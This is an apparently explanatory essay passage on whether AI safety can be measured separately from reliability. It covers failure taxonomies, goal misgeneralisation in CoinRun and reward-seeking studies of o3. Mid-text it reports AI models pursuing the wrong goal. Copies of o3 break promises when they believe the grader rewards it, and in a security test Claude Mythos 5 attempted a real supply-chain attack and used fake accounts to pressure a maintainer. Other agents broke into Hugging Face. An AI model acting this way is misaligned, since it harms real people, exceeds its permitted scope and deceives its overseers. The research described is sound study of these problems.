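| Communication | Falsified or overstated capabilities | An accounting "AI" that relied mostly on human accountants | No |
| Communication | Misrepresented capabilities | Face recognition sold to police with too low a default threshold for matches | Yes, if it works at the threshold in the manual |

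A system could meet its specification and still count as broken under at least six of the ten types of failure. Raji and colleagues accept that meeting the vendor's claims is an incomplete definition of working, because the vendor's specification may not solve the problem. They include the cost algorithm Obermeyer studied among their examples of AI that doesn't work, because it ranked healthier patients above sicker ones.

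Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "work" means. A critic who says the cost algorithm worked means that it predicted costs. When Raji and colleagues say it did not work, they mean that it failed at its true purpose, which was to find the sickest patients. Both are correct, and either way an engineer who tested only the cost predictions would have missed the harm.

But a good part of their argument doesn't depend on the definition. The Epic Sepsis Model, which they also discuss, was software meant to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports. An ordinary accuracy test at each hospital would have revealed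 these problems without a separate principle of safety.

Raji and colleagues' claim that ethical debate neglects such failures is less convincing. They write that the OECD's AI principles contain no explicit expectation of basic functionality, but the OECD requires systems to "function appropriately". The Australian practitioners Sanderson and colleagues interviewed also talked more about accuracy than about harm, although Raji and colleagues were mainly criticising policy and scholarship.

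The taxonomy has had some influence on policy. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces it in a section on products that don't function properly. The same section weakens the argument that performance is easy to measure, at least for general-purpose models. According to the report, evaluators struggle to design representative tests for these models, so it is hard to say definitively whether the models work.

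The evidence is also getting old. The incidents that Raji and colleagues collected date from 2012 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and many involved simple prediction tools. As AI products become more capable, systems that don't work will probably cause fewer harms, and a larger share will come from systems that correctly follow a bad specification. This is a guess, though, and failures of the first kind will continue wherever organisations buy software without testing it.

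### What the counts can show

No database answers the question of how often harm comes from systems that work as specified. Several come close enough to be misread.

Raji and colleagues drew partly on AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. From more than 800 cases they kept 283, or about 35% at most. That percentage isn't an estimate of how often AI harms come from failures rather than from working systems, because they kept a case only if someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven and the harm came from a failure of the technology. The total can't be used to work out how many of the other 500 or so cases were excluded under each condition. The researchers were also looking for examples from which to build a taxonomy, so they didn't need a representative sample.

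The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks by intent. In its first version, in 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues gathered 777 risks from 43 frameworks and coded 37% as unintentional, 35% as intentional, and the rest as having no clearly specified intent. These are risks that people have described, not events, so the percentages reflect what authors write about. Sorting by intent also doesn't show whether a system worked as specified. The harms from the cost algorithm and the sepsis model would both count as unintentional, although the algorithm met its specification and the sepsis model performed badly.

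The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2026 edition keeps the classes from 2025. As *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* summarises the 2025 edition, malfunctions include reliability problems, bias and loss of control, while systemic risks come from widespread use and include effects on jobs, privacy and the environment. AI that works can cause systemic harm, but a single product that accurately follows a bad specification doesn't clearly fit any of the three classes. The cost algorithm's bias would presumably count as a malfunction, even though the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both races.

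Dobbe also objects to calling the results of malfunctions "unintended harm", because it is unclear whose intentions matter. Dobbe holds developers responsible for preventing malfunctions they could have foreseen, even if those malfunctions surprise users. In Robodebt, for example, the pilot gave officials a forecast of the inaccurate debts.

Counts of incidents are hard to interpret because a case enters a public database only after somebody notices it. A wrongful arrest has an identifiable victim and a visible error. A patient who never hears about a care programme has no reason to complain, and only an audit of thousands of records revealed that pattern. This suggests that databases undercount harm from systems that meet their specifications. But the sepsis model's failures were also hidden, because doctors saw one alert at a time. Nobody knows whether harm from systems that work as specified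 goes unnoticed more often than harm from systems that don't.

Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm, because some incidents hurt far more people than others. Suppose a database has ten entries. Nine are malfunctions that each hurt 100 people, and the tenth is a system that correctly applied a bad rule and hurt 400,000. Malfunctions then make up 90% of the incidents but only about 0.2% of the people harmed. If one of the malfunctions had instead hurt several million people, malfunctions would account for most of the people harmed.

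Even with perfect reporting, classifying cases would require judgement. One researcher could count Robodebt as a working system because it averaged incomes as specified, while another could count it as a failure because it double-counted some incomes and broke the law. Johnson and Holloway found the same difficulty with software bugs. Database compilers could reduce the problem by recording separately whether a system met its written specification, whether it served its wider purpose, and whether anyone had warned of the harm. For Robodebt's averaged debts, they would record that the system met its specification but did not serve its wider purpose, and that someone had warned of the harm.

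## Can an AI model robustly pursue the wrong goal?

The cost algorithm, Robodebt and the GPT-4o update all did well by the measures their designers chose, but those measures poorly captured what the designers wanted. Even with the right measure, developers can reward exactly the behaviour they want and still produce a model that has become very good at something else.

"Goal" here means the outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. The word doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

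### Verification and validity

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the article's priorities.

An engineer who verifies a system proves a statement of this form:

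if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ

For the gate sensor, φ might be that the lens is clean, and ψ that the sensor reports any car within a tenth of a second.

A system with such a proof can still go wrong in two ways, as Russell and colleagues explain. The assumption φ may be false, for example because mud covers the lens. Or the system may satisfy the requirement ψ, but people dislike the result because ψ was a bad requirement. Their example of the second problem is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it does best by repeatedly dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have described how clean the floor is.

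No proof can rule out a bad requirement ψ, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check it against. Leveson, an accident investigator, makes much the same point when she warns about unsafe requirements.

### Robust skills and robust goals

Validity covers any mismatch between a system and what people want from it. Alignment researchers later singled out one that appears only when a trained model runs in new conditions.

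Mikulik (2019) gave an early statement of this idea in *2-D Robustness*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI alignment. The idea came out of work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on "mesa-optimisers", trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Mikulik notes that developers can expect such a model to behave well in training because they select it for its results there. Outside training, the model's skills and its goal can hold up or fail separately, hence the two dimensions in the title.

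Robustness of capabilities is how well a model keeps its skills when conditions change, and robustness of goals is how well it keeps using those skills for the purpose its designers intended. A delivery robot that falls over on ice has lost its skills. If it crosses the ice easily but delivers the parcel to the wrong house because it had learned to head for red doors, it has kept its skills but is pursuing the wrong goal.

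Hubinger, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, fitted these ideas into a larger scheme the following year. Hubinger's term for robustness of goals is "objective robustness", and "outer alignment" means roughly that the objective the developers train on is a good one. The scheme has two main steps:

- outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment (the model pursues the right goal)
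- intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment (the model's effects on the world are acceptable)

The arrows are implications, so solving the problems on the left should solve the one on the right. Capability robustness appears only in the second step, and Hubinger defines it as performing well on the model's own "behavioral objective". A model with a bad goal can therefore be as capability-robust as a model with a good one.

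### How training can produce the skills without the goal

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, and rewarded them for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often straight past the coin.

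The agents' reward had been correct throughout. The goal went wrong in these steps:

1. In every training level, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end called for the same moves, so both goals earned the same reward.
2. Training changes a model in response to reward, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. Which one an agent learned depended on something else, perhaps on which was easier for the network to pick up.
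3. Both goals required running, jumping and avoiding obstacles, so training strengthened those skills either way.
4. Once the coin moved, the two goals called for different moves, and the agents used their skills to reach the end of the level.

Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Imagine two agents that are equally good at the game and can get where they are heading in 95% of levels:

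| Agent | Coins collected, coin at the end | Coins collected, coin elsewhere | Levels in which the agent gets where it is heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the coin | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Heads for the end | 95% | 20%, by accident | 95% |

A developer who looks only at results with the coin at the end can't tell the two agents apart, and neither can the training process. If the coin is somewhere else in a fraction q of the training levels, however, the agent that heads for the coin does better in training by:

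q × (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.75q

When q is zero, there is no difference. If the coin is elsewhere in a tenth of the levels, the difference is 7.5 percentage points, which provides a training signal. Langosco and colleagues found that varying the coin's position in some training levels reduced the problem.

The CoinRun evidence is old and comes from small agents that could play only one game. The same thing can happen in models that aren't agents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2018 study of a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than signs of the disease. That shortcut works as long as the same hospitals continue to have more pneumonia patients.

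### When the stated objective is wrong

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with specification gaming, in which a model finds a way to score well on a stated objective that is itself wrong. The robot vacuum cleaner is an example of specification gaming. Another is an agent trained to earn points in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

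In terms of φ and ψ, the vacuum cleaner's designers wrote a bad requirement. Langosco and colleagues gave CoinRun's agents a good requirement, but training depended on the assumption that the coin is at the right-hand end, which stopped being true.

The two problems also come to light at different times. The boat went in circles during training, where anyone watching could see it, while the CoinRun agents looked faultless until researchers moved the coin. But developers can miss specification gaming too, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery.

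### Models that try to please the grader

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning on a very large scale, and automated graders score much of the models' output. A model with enough information about its training can learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that instead of what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking differs from specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) illustrates the difference with the boat, which exploits its reward without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without gaming its specification. Suppose it could cheat on a programming task by writing in the answers that the tests expect, but it reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the task properly. Its good behaviour then depends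 on a belief about the grader.

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, just as the two agents did when the coin was at the end of the level. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did the equivalent of moving the coin by changing what the model believed about its grader.

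They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other version swapped these preferences. If each copy leans more than the other toward what the grader rewards in its version, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training documents instead of putting the information in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised it as a test.

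Changing only the models' beliefs about the grader would not have been enough, because in early trials, models that learned what one authority preferred often inferred that other authorities wanted the same thing. A model might then follow the grader to serve its users. Setting the grader's preference against the users' preference rules out that explanation. The team also tested the method on models it had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

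The main results concern OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The researchers used copies saved at different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model made a promise to a supervisor and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
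|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later copy was able to keep a promise, since it kept 91% of them when it believed honesty would be rewarded. More training had left this ability intact but made its use depend on the grader. In tests of coding style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence tended to grow during training. Comparisons between other authorities changed little, so the model had not simply become more suggestible in general.

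These copies are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and most of the tests involved programming, where graders are especially prominent. The effect may also vary between models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This result counts against Meinke's broader statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, though one small project on one model can't overturn the o3 results.

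Reward-seeking may also persist despite the remedy that worked in CoinRun. Varying the coin's position helped because the agent with the wrong goal then lost reward. A model that correctly predicts its grader loses no reward, however varied the training is. If the grader makes mistakes, the model can even earn more reward than one with the intended goal by exploiting them.

More varied training might make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Knowing how graders judge work is useful in almost every environment, unlike knowing where the coins usually are in one game. *Physics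 of RL*, an online post, reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking can take over, even if it is very rare at the start, if training is varied enough.

### An attack during a security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

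In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack (getting malicious code into software that other people use). It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that the incident was serious but caused no real-world harm. Under a broader definition that includes psychological and social damage, what happened to the maintainer might still count as harm.

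The attack could have come from a factual mistake, though it looks like skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it sincerely believed this, better judgement would correct the mistake without any change of goal.

The follow-up investigation makes this explanation less convincing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model's arguments for thinking the people were simulated were invalid. The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. AISI also found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. These results don't prove what the model's goal was, because its answer to a direct question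 may not reflect what produces its actions, but they suggest that better information would not have been enough to prevent the attacks.

The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

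Another incident that month fits reward-seeking more closely. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside evaluator METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Meinke points out that training had surely never rewarded this. On this account, the agents had learned to pursue high scores, which led them to break in when they faced a new situation.

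### Why more robustness can mean more danger

A model that loses its skills in unfamiliar conditions usually becomes useless, and people notice. If it keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, it continues to act competently, and its work may look successful to anyone who doesn't examine it closely.

The difference is largest in long tasks. If an attack takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that the whole attack works is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If better training raises each step's chance to 99%, the whole attack's chance rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The same improvement would help just as much with 50 steps of useful programming, which is why developers want it. They can't easily train a model to recover from errors, work around obstacles and keep going for hours only when its goal is the right one.

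More capable models may also be harder to catch misbehaving. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that further training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading an imperfect safety monitor.

Correcting a wrong goal is difficult for a related reason. Developers normally train against bad behaviour when they find it, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may learn from this only that graders penalise the behaviour in that particular setting. It would then pass the next alignment test without having changed as the developers hoped. Developers also want a model's values to resist retraining by an attacker, but if those values are wrong, the same resistance will make them harder for the developers to correct.

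Robust capabilities are not bad in themselves. A medical model with the right goal should keep its skills when it is deployed at a new hospital, because patients could suffer if it didn't.

### Is a wrong goal just a lack of robustness?

Someone who prefers a joint heading can reply that goal misgeneralisation is a robustness failure. A system lacks robustness if its performance falls when its surroundings change, and the CoinRun agents collected coins in one setting but missed them in another. A broad enough concept of robustness would therefore include alignment.

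Alignment researchers often talk this way themselves. Mikulik opens a post by calling mesa-optimisation "a kind of robustness problem". Russell and colleagues placed both verification and validity under research for "robust AI", meaning that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". AISI describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits people have given it.

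The reply is right about CoinRun. The coin's position is a condition like mud on a lens, and a tester who thought to vary it would have found the problem with an ordinary robustness test.

A single robustness score would still be misleading. Suppose the table included a third, clumsy agent that heads for the coin but falls into so many pits in the new levels that it collects only 20% of the coins. It would score the same as the skilled agent that runs past them. Practice at jumping would help the clumsy agent collect more coins, but it would only help the skilled agent reach the end of the level more often. Langosco and colleagues avoided this confusion by counting the levels where an agent died or got stuck separately from those where it reached the end without the coin.

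A commenter on Mikulik's post proposed a more general measurement for systems whose goal is less obvious. Researchers would use a model's behaviour in new conditions to infer what goal it seems to pursue there. They would then train a fresh model on that goal and count how many training steps it needs to do equally well. A high count would mean that the original model had kept a lot of skill, whatever its goal.

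The inference in the first step is difficult because, in principle, any behaviour could be a skilful attempt at a strange goal or a clumsy attempt at a normal one. Experiments can help distinguish the two, as when the later copy of o3 kept its promises once it believed that honesty was to its advantage. But the line between skills and goals will sometimes be a matter of interpretation, which somewhat strengthens the reply.

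Specification gaming fits the reply much less well. The vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt in the first room it enters, even though its sensor is clean and nobody is attacking it, so no departure from normal conditions explains its behaviour. This is a lack of robustness only if we judge performance by what the designers wanted instead of what they asked for. Russell and colleagues used the word this way, but then "robust" means little more than "good". An engineer who tests the vacuum cleaner on carpets, on tiles and in the dark will still not discover that the requirement is wrong.

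Reward-seeking is hard to test for because the model's behavior depends on whether a competent grader is present, and a test is itself a kind of grading. Højmark and colleagues saw a model choose the users' preference over the grader's because it had concluded that graders would reward this choice. The broad concept of robustness covers the case of a model that behaves well only under supervision, but testers can't simply take the supervision away and watch, as Langosco's team could with the coin.

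Including alignment in robustness would also leave some harm uncovered, because alignment compares a model's goals with somebody's intentions. A drone that kills a civilian on its commander's orders has done what the commander intended.

A well-intentioned agent can still cause harm. A comment under *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* gives the example of an AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous AI. Hubinger's scheme implies that a good goal and robust capabilities together lead to acceptable effects, so the researcher must lack one of them. The commenter could not see in what sense the researcher lacks capability. Hubinger could answer that a fully capable researcher would have foreseen the danger, but this saves the scheme only if "capable" includes the ability to foresee harm.

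## Can safety be measured separately from reliability?

The clumsy CoinRun agent and the skilled one with the wrong goal would get the same robustness score, because both collected the same number of coins. A reliability score is similarly incomplete, because it measures how often a system meets its specification, but not how badly its failures hurt people or whether its successes hurt them too. Measuring this harm requires another metric, and researchers have tried several.

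In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made safety one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. They took the idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers consider how bad a failure would be as well as how often it happens. Their "reliability" is therefore much broader than the probability R(t), but they still score each dimension separately.

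### Four dimensions of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a fictional airline, where it can issue refunds and change bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

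Each model attempted each task five times. The team also rephrased the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. Another language model then checked the records for broken rules.

| Dimension | What the team measured | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Results varied between attempts in all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
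| Robustness | How much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or the user rephrases a request | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but many did worse on rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success | Recent models state their confidence more accurately, but on GAIA they are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
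| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare |

Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Safety improved noticeably while consistency did not, and larger models tended to be safer but less consistent. These differences suggest that safety and consistency are not the same property.

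Consistency is not quite what engineers mean by reliability, however. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency of outcomes as:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the proportion of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. But an agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because users can predict what it will do, although it would score zero on R(t).

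### The safety score

The team first wrote a list of constraints for scoring safety. The four for τ-bench required the agent to make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, check the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get round the airline's policies.

Compliance is the proportion of tasks in which the agent breaks none of these rules. When it does break one, the task gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether its worst violation is low, medium or high. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with violations, so a higher harm score means less harm. The two combine as follows:

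safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The product on the right is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. This is close to Guide 51's idea of risk, but Guide 51 does not specify how to combine the two.

Suppose two agents each carry out 1,000 tasks, with no more than one violation in any task:

| Agent | Violations | Compliance | Harm score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
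| A | 10 of high severity | 0.99 | 0 | 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 |
| B | 100 of low severity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975 |

Agent A has the better score, although it is the only one with any severe violations. An airline might well prefer agent B if B's violations were small overcharges and A's were leaks of passport details. Agent B would have the better score if a low-severity violation had a weight below 0.1 instead of 0.25, and testing cannot show which weight is right.

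The score also hides differences between agents. An agent with 40 low-severity violations would score 0.99, the same as agent A. Because severity is capped at 1, exposing one customer's records could count as much as exposing a million customers' records.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon" that an average can hide. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, and ten severe violations lower its safety score from 1.00 to 0.99. An average of all four would fall from 0.85 to 0.8475, which few people would notice. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

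This is a good reason to keep safety separate, but it also counts against the team's safety score, which is itself an average. The number of violations at each severity level would be more informative, and the team does publish a chart of these counts for τ-bench.

Rare violations are hard to measure. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 runs. If an agent commits a severe violation once in 1,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent, its chance of finishing all 130 without one is 0.999¹³⁰, or about 88%. A perfect score on so few runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be safe when it handles thousands of customers a day.

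### What the safety score leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean "bounded operational severity". They introduce it as how bad the consequences are when an agent fails, but their score covers slightly more, because the judging model checks every task for violations. An agent that gives a customer the right refund without checking their identity completes its task but still loses marks for safety.

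The most common violation, however, was charging or refunding the wrong amount, an ordinary error that a test of accuracy could have caught. So the safety score on τ-bench partly duplicates the measure of success, though it also measures something separate.

The score also leaves out any harm that nobody listed. If the airline's policy were to refuse refunds that the law requires, an agent that followed the policy would have no violations. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and alignment from their study, and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

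### Dangerous errors in air traffic control

A list of constraints is more convincing when it comes from people who know the dangers. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information in a radio message. They used the answers to score language models.

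In their first test, eight models had to pick out the details of 500 messages from controllers to pilots. The usual accuracy score for this work, called F1, treats every detail alike. Chang and colleagues instead gave an aircraft's callsign or altitude a weight of 1, a radio frequency 0.4, and the name of the controller to contact 0.2. They then combined the details so that one serious mistake could not disappear among many trivial successes. For a single instruction, their score works out at roughly:

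10^(−5m)

Here m is the weighted share of the required details that the model got wrong. In one example, a model confuses the airport's ground controller with its tower controller, so m is 0.08 and the score is 0.39. In another, it mistakes flight level 240 (about 24,000 feet) for flight level 250 in an instruction to descend, so m is 0.32 and the score is 0.02. A simple weighted average would have given 0.68 for the second error.

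The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the new measure. Chang and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that ordinary scores overstate how far people can rely on these models. The gap alone is weak evidence, because the formula punishes mistakes so heavily that almost any model would score lower on it. The two measures also put the eight models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. (A correlation of 1 would mean exactly the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order.)

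A comparison with human judgement is more persuasive. Controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the outputs were, and their ratings correlated more strongly with the new measure (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

The second test separates accuracy from danger more clearly. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 such exchanges, most with a planted error, and asked models whether the pilot had repeated the instruction correctly and, if not, how dangerous the mistake was.

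| Model, without extra training or guidance | Correctly judged whether the pilot was right | Chose the right level of danger | Rated the danger too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen-Plus | 77.8% | 53.0% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% | 24.4% | 3.1% |

Of the first two models, GPT-4o mini was slightly more accurate at spotting mistakes, but it underrated the danger about nine times as often as the other.

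The last column isn't enough by itself either. Llama rarely underrated a danger, but it chose the right level in fewer than a quarter of the exchanges, so it must usually have rated the danger too high. A model that rated every exchange as an emergency would never underrate a danger, but controllers would soon ignore its warnings.

The team planted equal numbers of each type of error, so these percentages don't predict how often a model would make errors in real use. The study does show that a developer can improve accuracy and safety together. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with extra weight on the most critical details led to higher scores than ordinary training on both F1 (0.772 against 0.700) and the new measure (0.686 against 0.515).

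### Counterfactual harm

Both methods require experts to decide in advance which mistakes matter. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proposed a more general definition, which compares what happened to a person with what would have happened if the system had acted differently (the counterfactual).

Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who have it if doctors do nothing. Two treatments are available:

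| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60% and does nothing for 40% | Cures 80% and kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 60% + half of 40% = 80% | 80% |
| Patients who survive but would have died untreated | Half of 60% = 30% | Half of 80% = 40% |
| Patients who die but would have survived untreated | 0% | Half of 20% = 10% |

The two treatments are equally reliable in that each saves 80% of patients. But one in ten patients given treatment 2 is killed by it and would have lived without it, while treatment 1 never makes anyone worse off. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

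They define the harm of an action as the average, over everything that might have happened, of:

max(0, U(default) − U(action))

U is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are, and the default is what the action is compared with, such as giving no treatment. Since negative differences count as zero, a benefit to one patient can't cancel out harm to another. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

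A designer can then make a system avoid harm by having it maximise U − λ × harm. The larger λ is, the more benefit the system will give up to avoid making someone worse off. Richens and colleagues tried this on a model of the drug aripiprazole built from clinical trial data. By their calculation, a dose somewhat below the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the drug's effect.

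They also proved a theorem about scores that depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, such as a survival rate or a user rating. Most machine learning systems maximise a score of this kind. According to the theorem, for any such score there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the system may choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would have served the person at least as well on average and caused less expected harm. Retraining the system after the change doesn't solve the problem if the score stays the same.

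The theorem assumes that there is a default and at least two other actions, and that the best result of each is better than the worst result of any other. In other words, the person has to care about what happens, not just which action the system takes. The proof also covers only single actions by a single agent, and assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It shows that a harmful change in conditions exists, but not that one is likely.

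### Objections to counterfactual harm

The definition needs a default for comparison, and the choice of default can determine whether a system counts as harmful. For example, the American health-care algorithm passed over some sick patients because their predicted costs were low. It did them no harm if the default is having no extra-care programme, since they are no worse off than they would be without one, but it harmed them if the default is a programme that admits the sickest patients first.

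Harm is also hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients survive without a treatment and 80% survive with it. The 20% who died after treatment might all have died anyway, or might all have lived without it, so the trial is compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues accept that outcome statistics cannot determine the harm and rely on a causal model, so their measure is only as accurate as that model.

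*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will in general lead to more deaths than one based on outcomes alone. For example, a third treatment for the same disease might cure 85% of patients and kill 15%. Its harm is half of 15%, or 0.075. With λ equal to 1, it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, while treatment 1 scores 0.80. The system would therefore choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die than with the third treatment.

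Someone who thinks it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than for a disease to do so might accept that, but someone who only wants as many survivors as possible would not. The formula expresses this ethical disagreement as a number, λ.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found another problem, using a hypothetical comparison of tuberculosis treatments. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would. Weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the treatment that helped at least as many patients as it harmed would keep moving from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and back to no treatment.

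This objection applies to a simpler definition, which counts how many people end up worse off but not by how much. The 2022 version accounts for the size of each loss. If the default stays fixed, it also gives every treatment a single score, so it can't rank treatment A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Despite these objections, researchers still use the idea. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies it to an AI system's own beliefs, and concludes that an observer can estimate from the system's behaviour how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause.

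### Do safety tests measure capability?

If scores on safety tests mostly rose with a model's general capability, a separate safety score would add little to an ordinary performance test. Capability differs from reliability, since a capable model can be inconsistent, but the two overlap enough for this to bear on whether safety can be measured separately from reliability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to check this across a wide range of tests. They combined a dozen standard benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each model. They then calculated how strongly that score correlated with models' results on each safety test. For about half of the safety tests, the correlation was strong. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which companies present a more capable model as a safer one.

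| Safety test (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back to them | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

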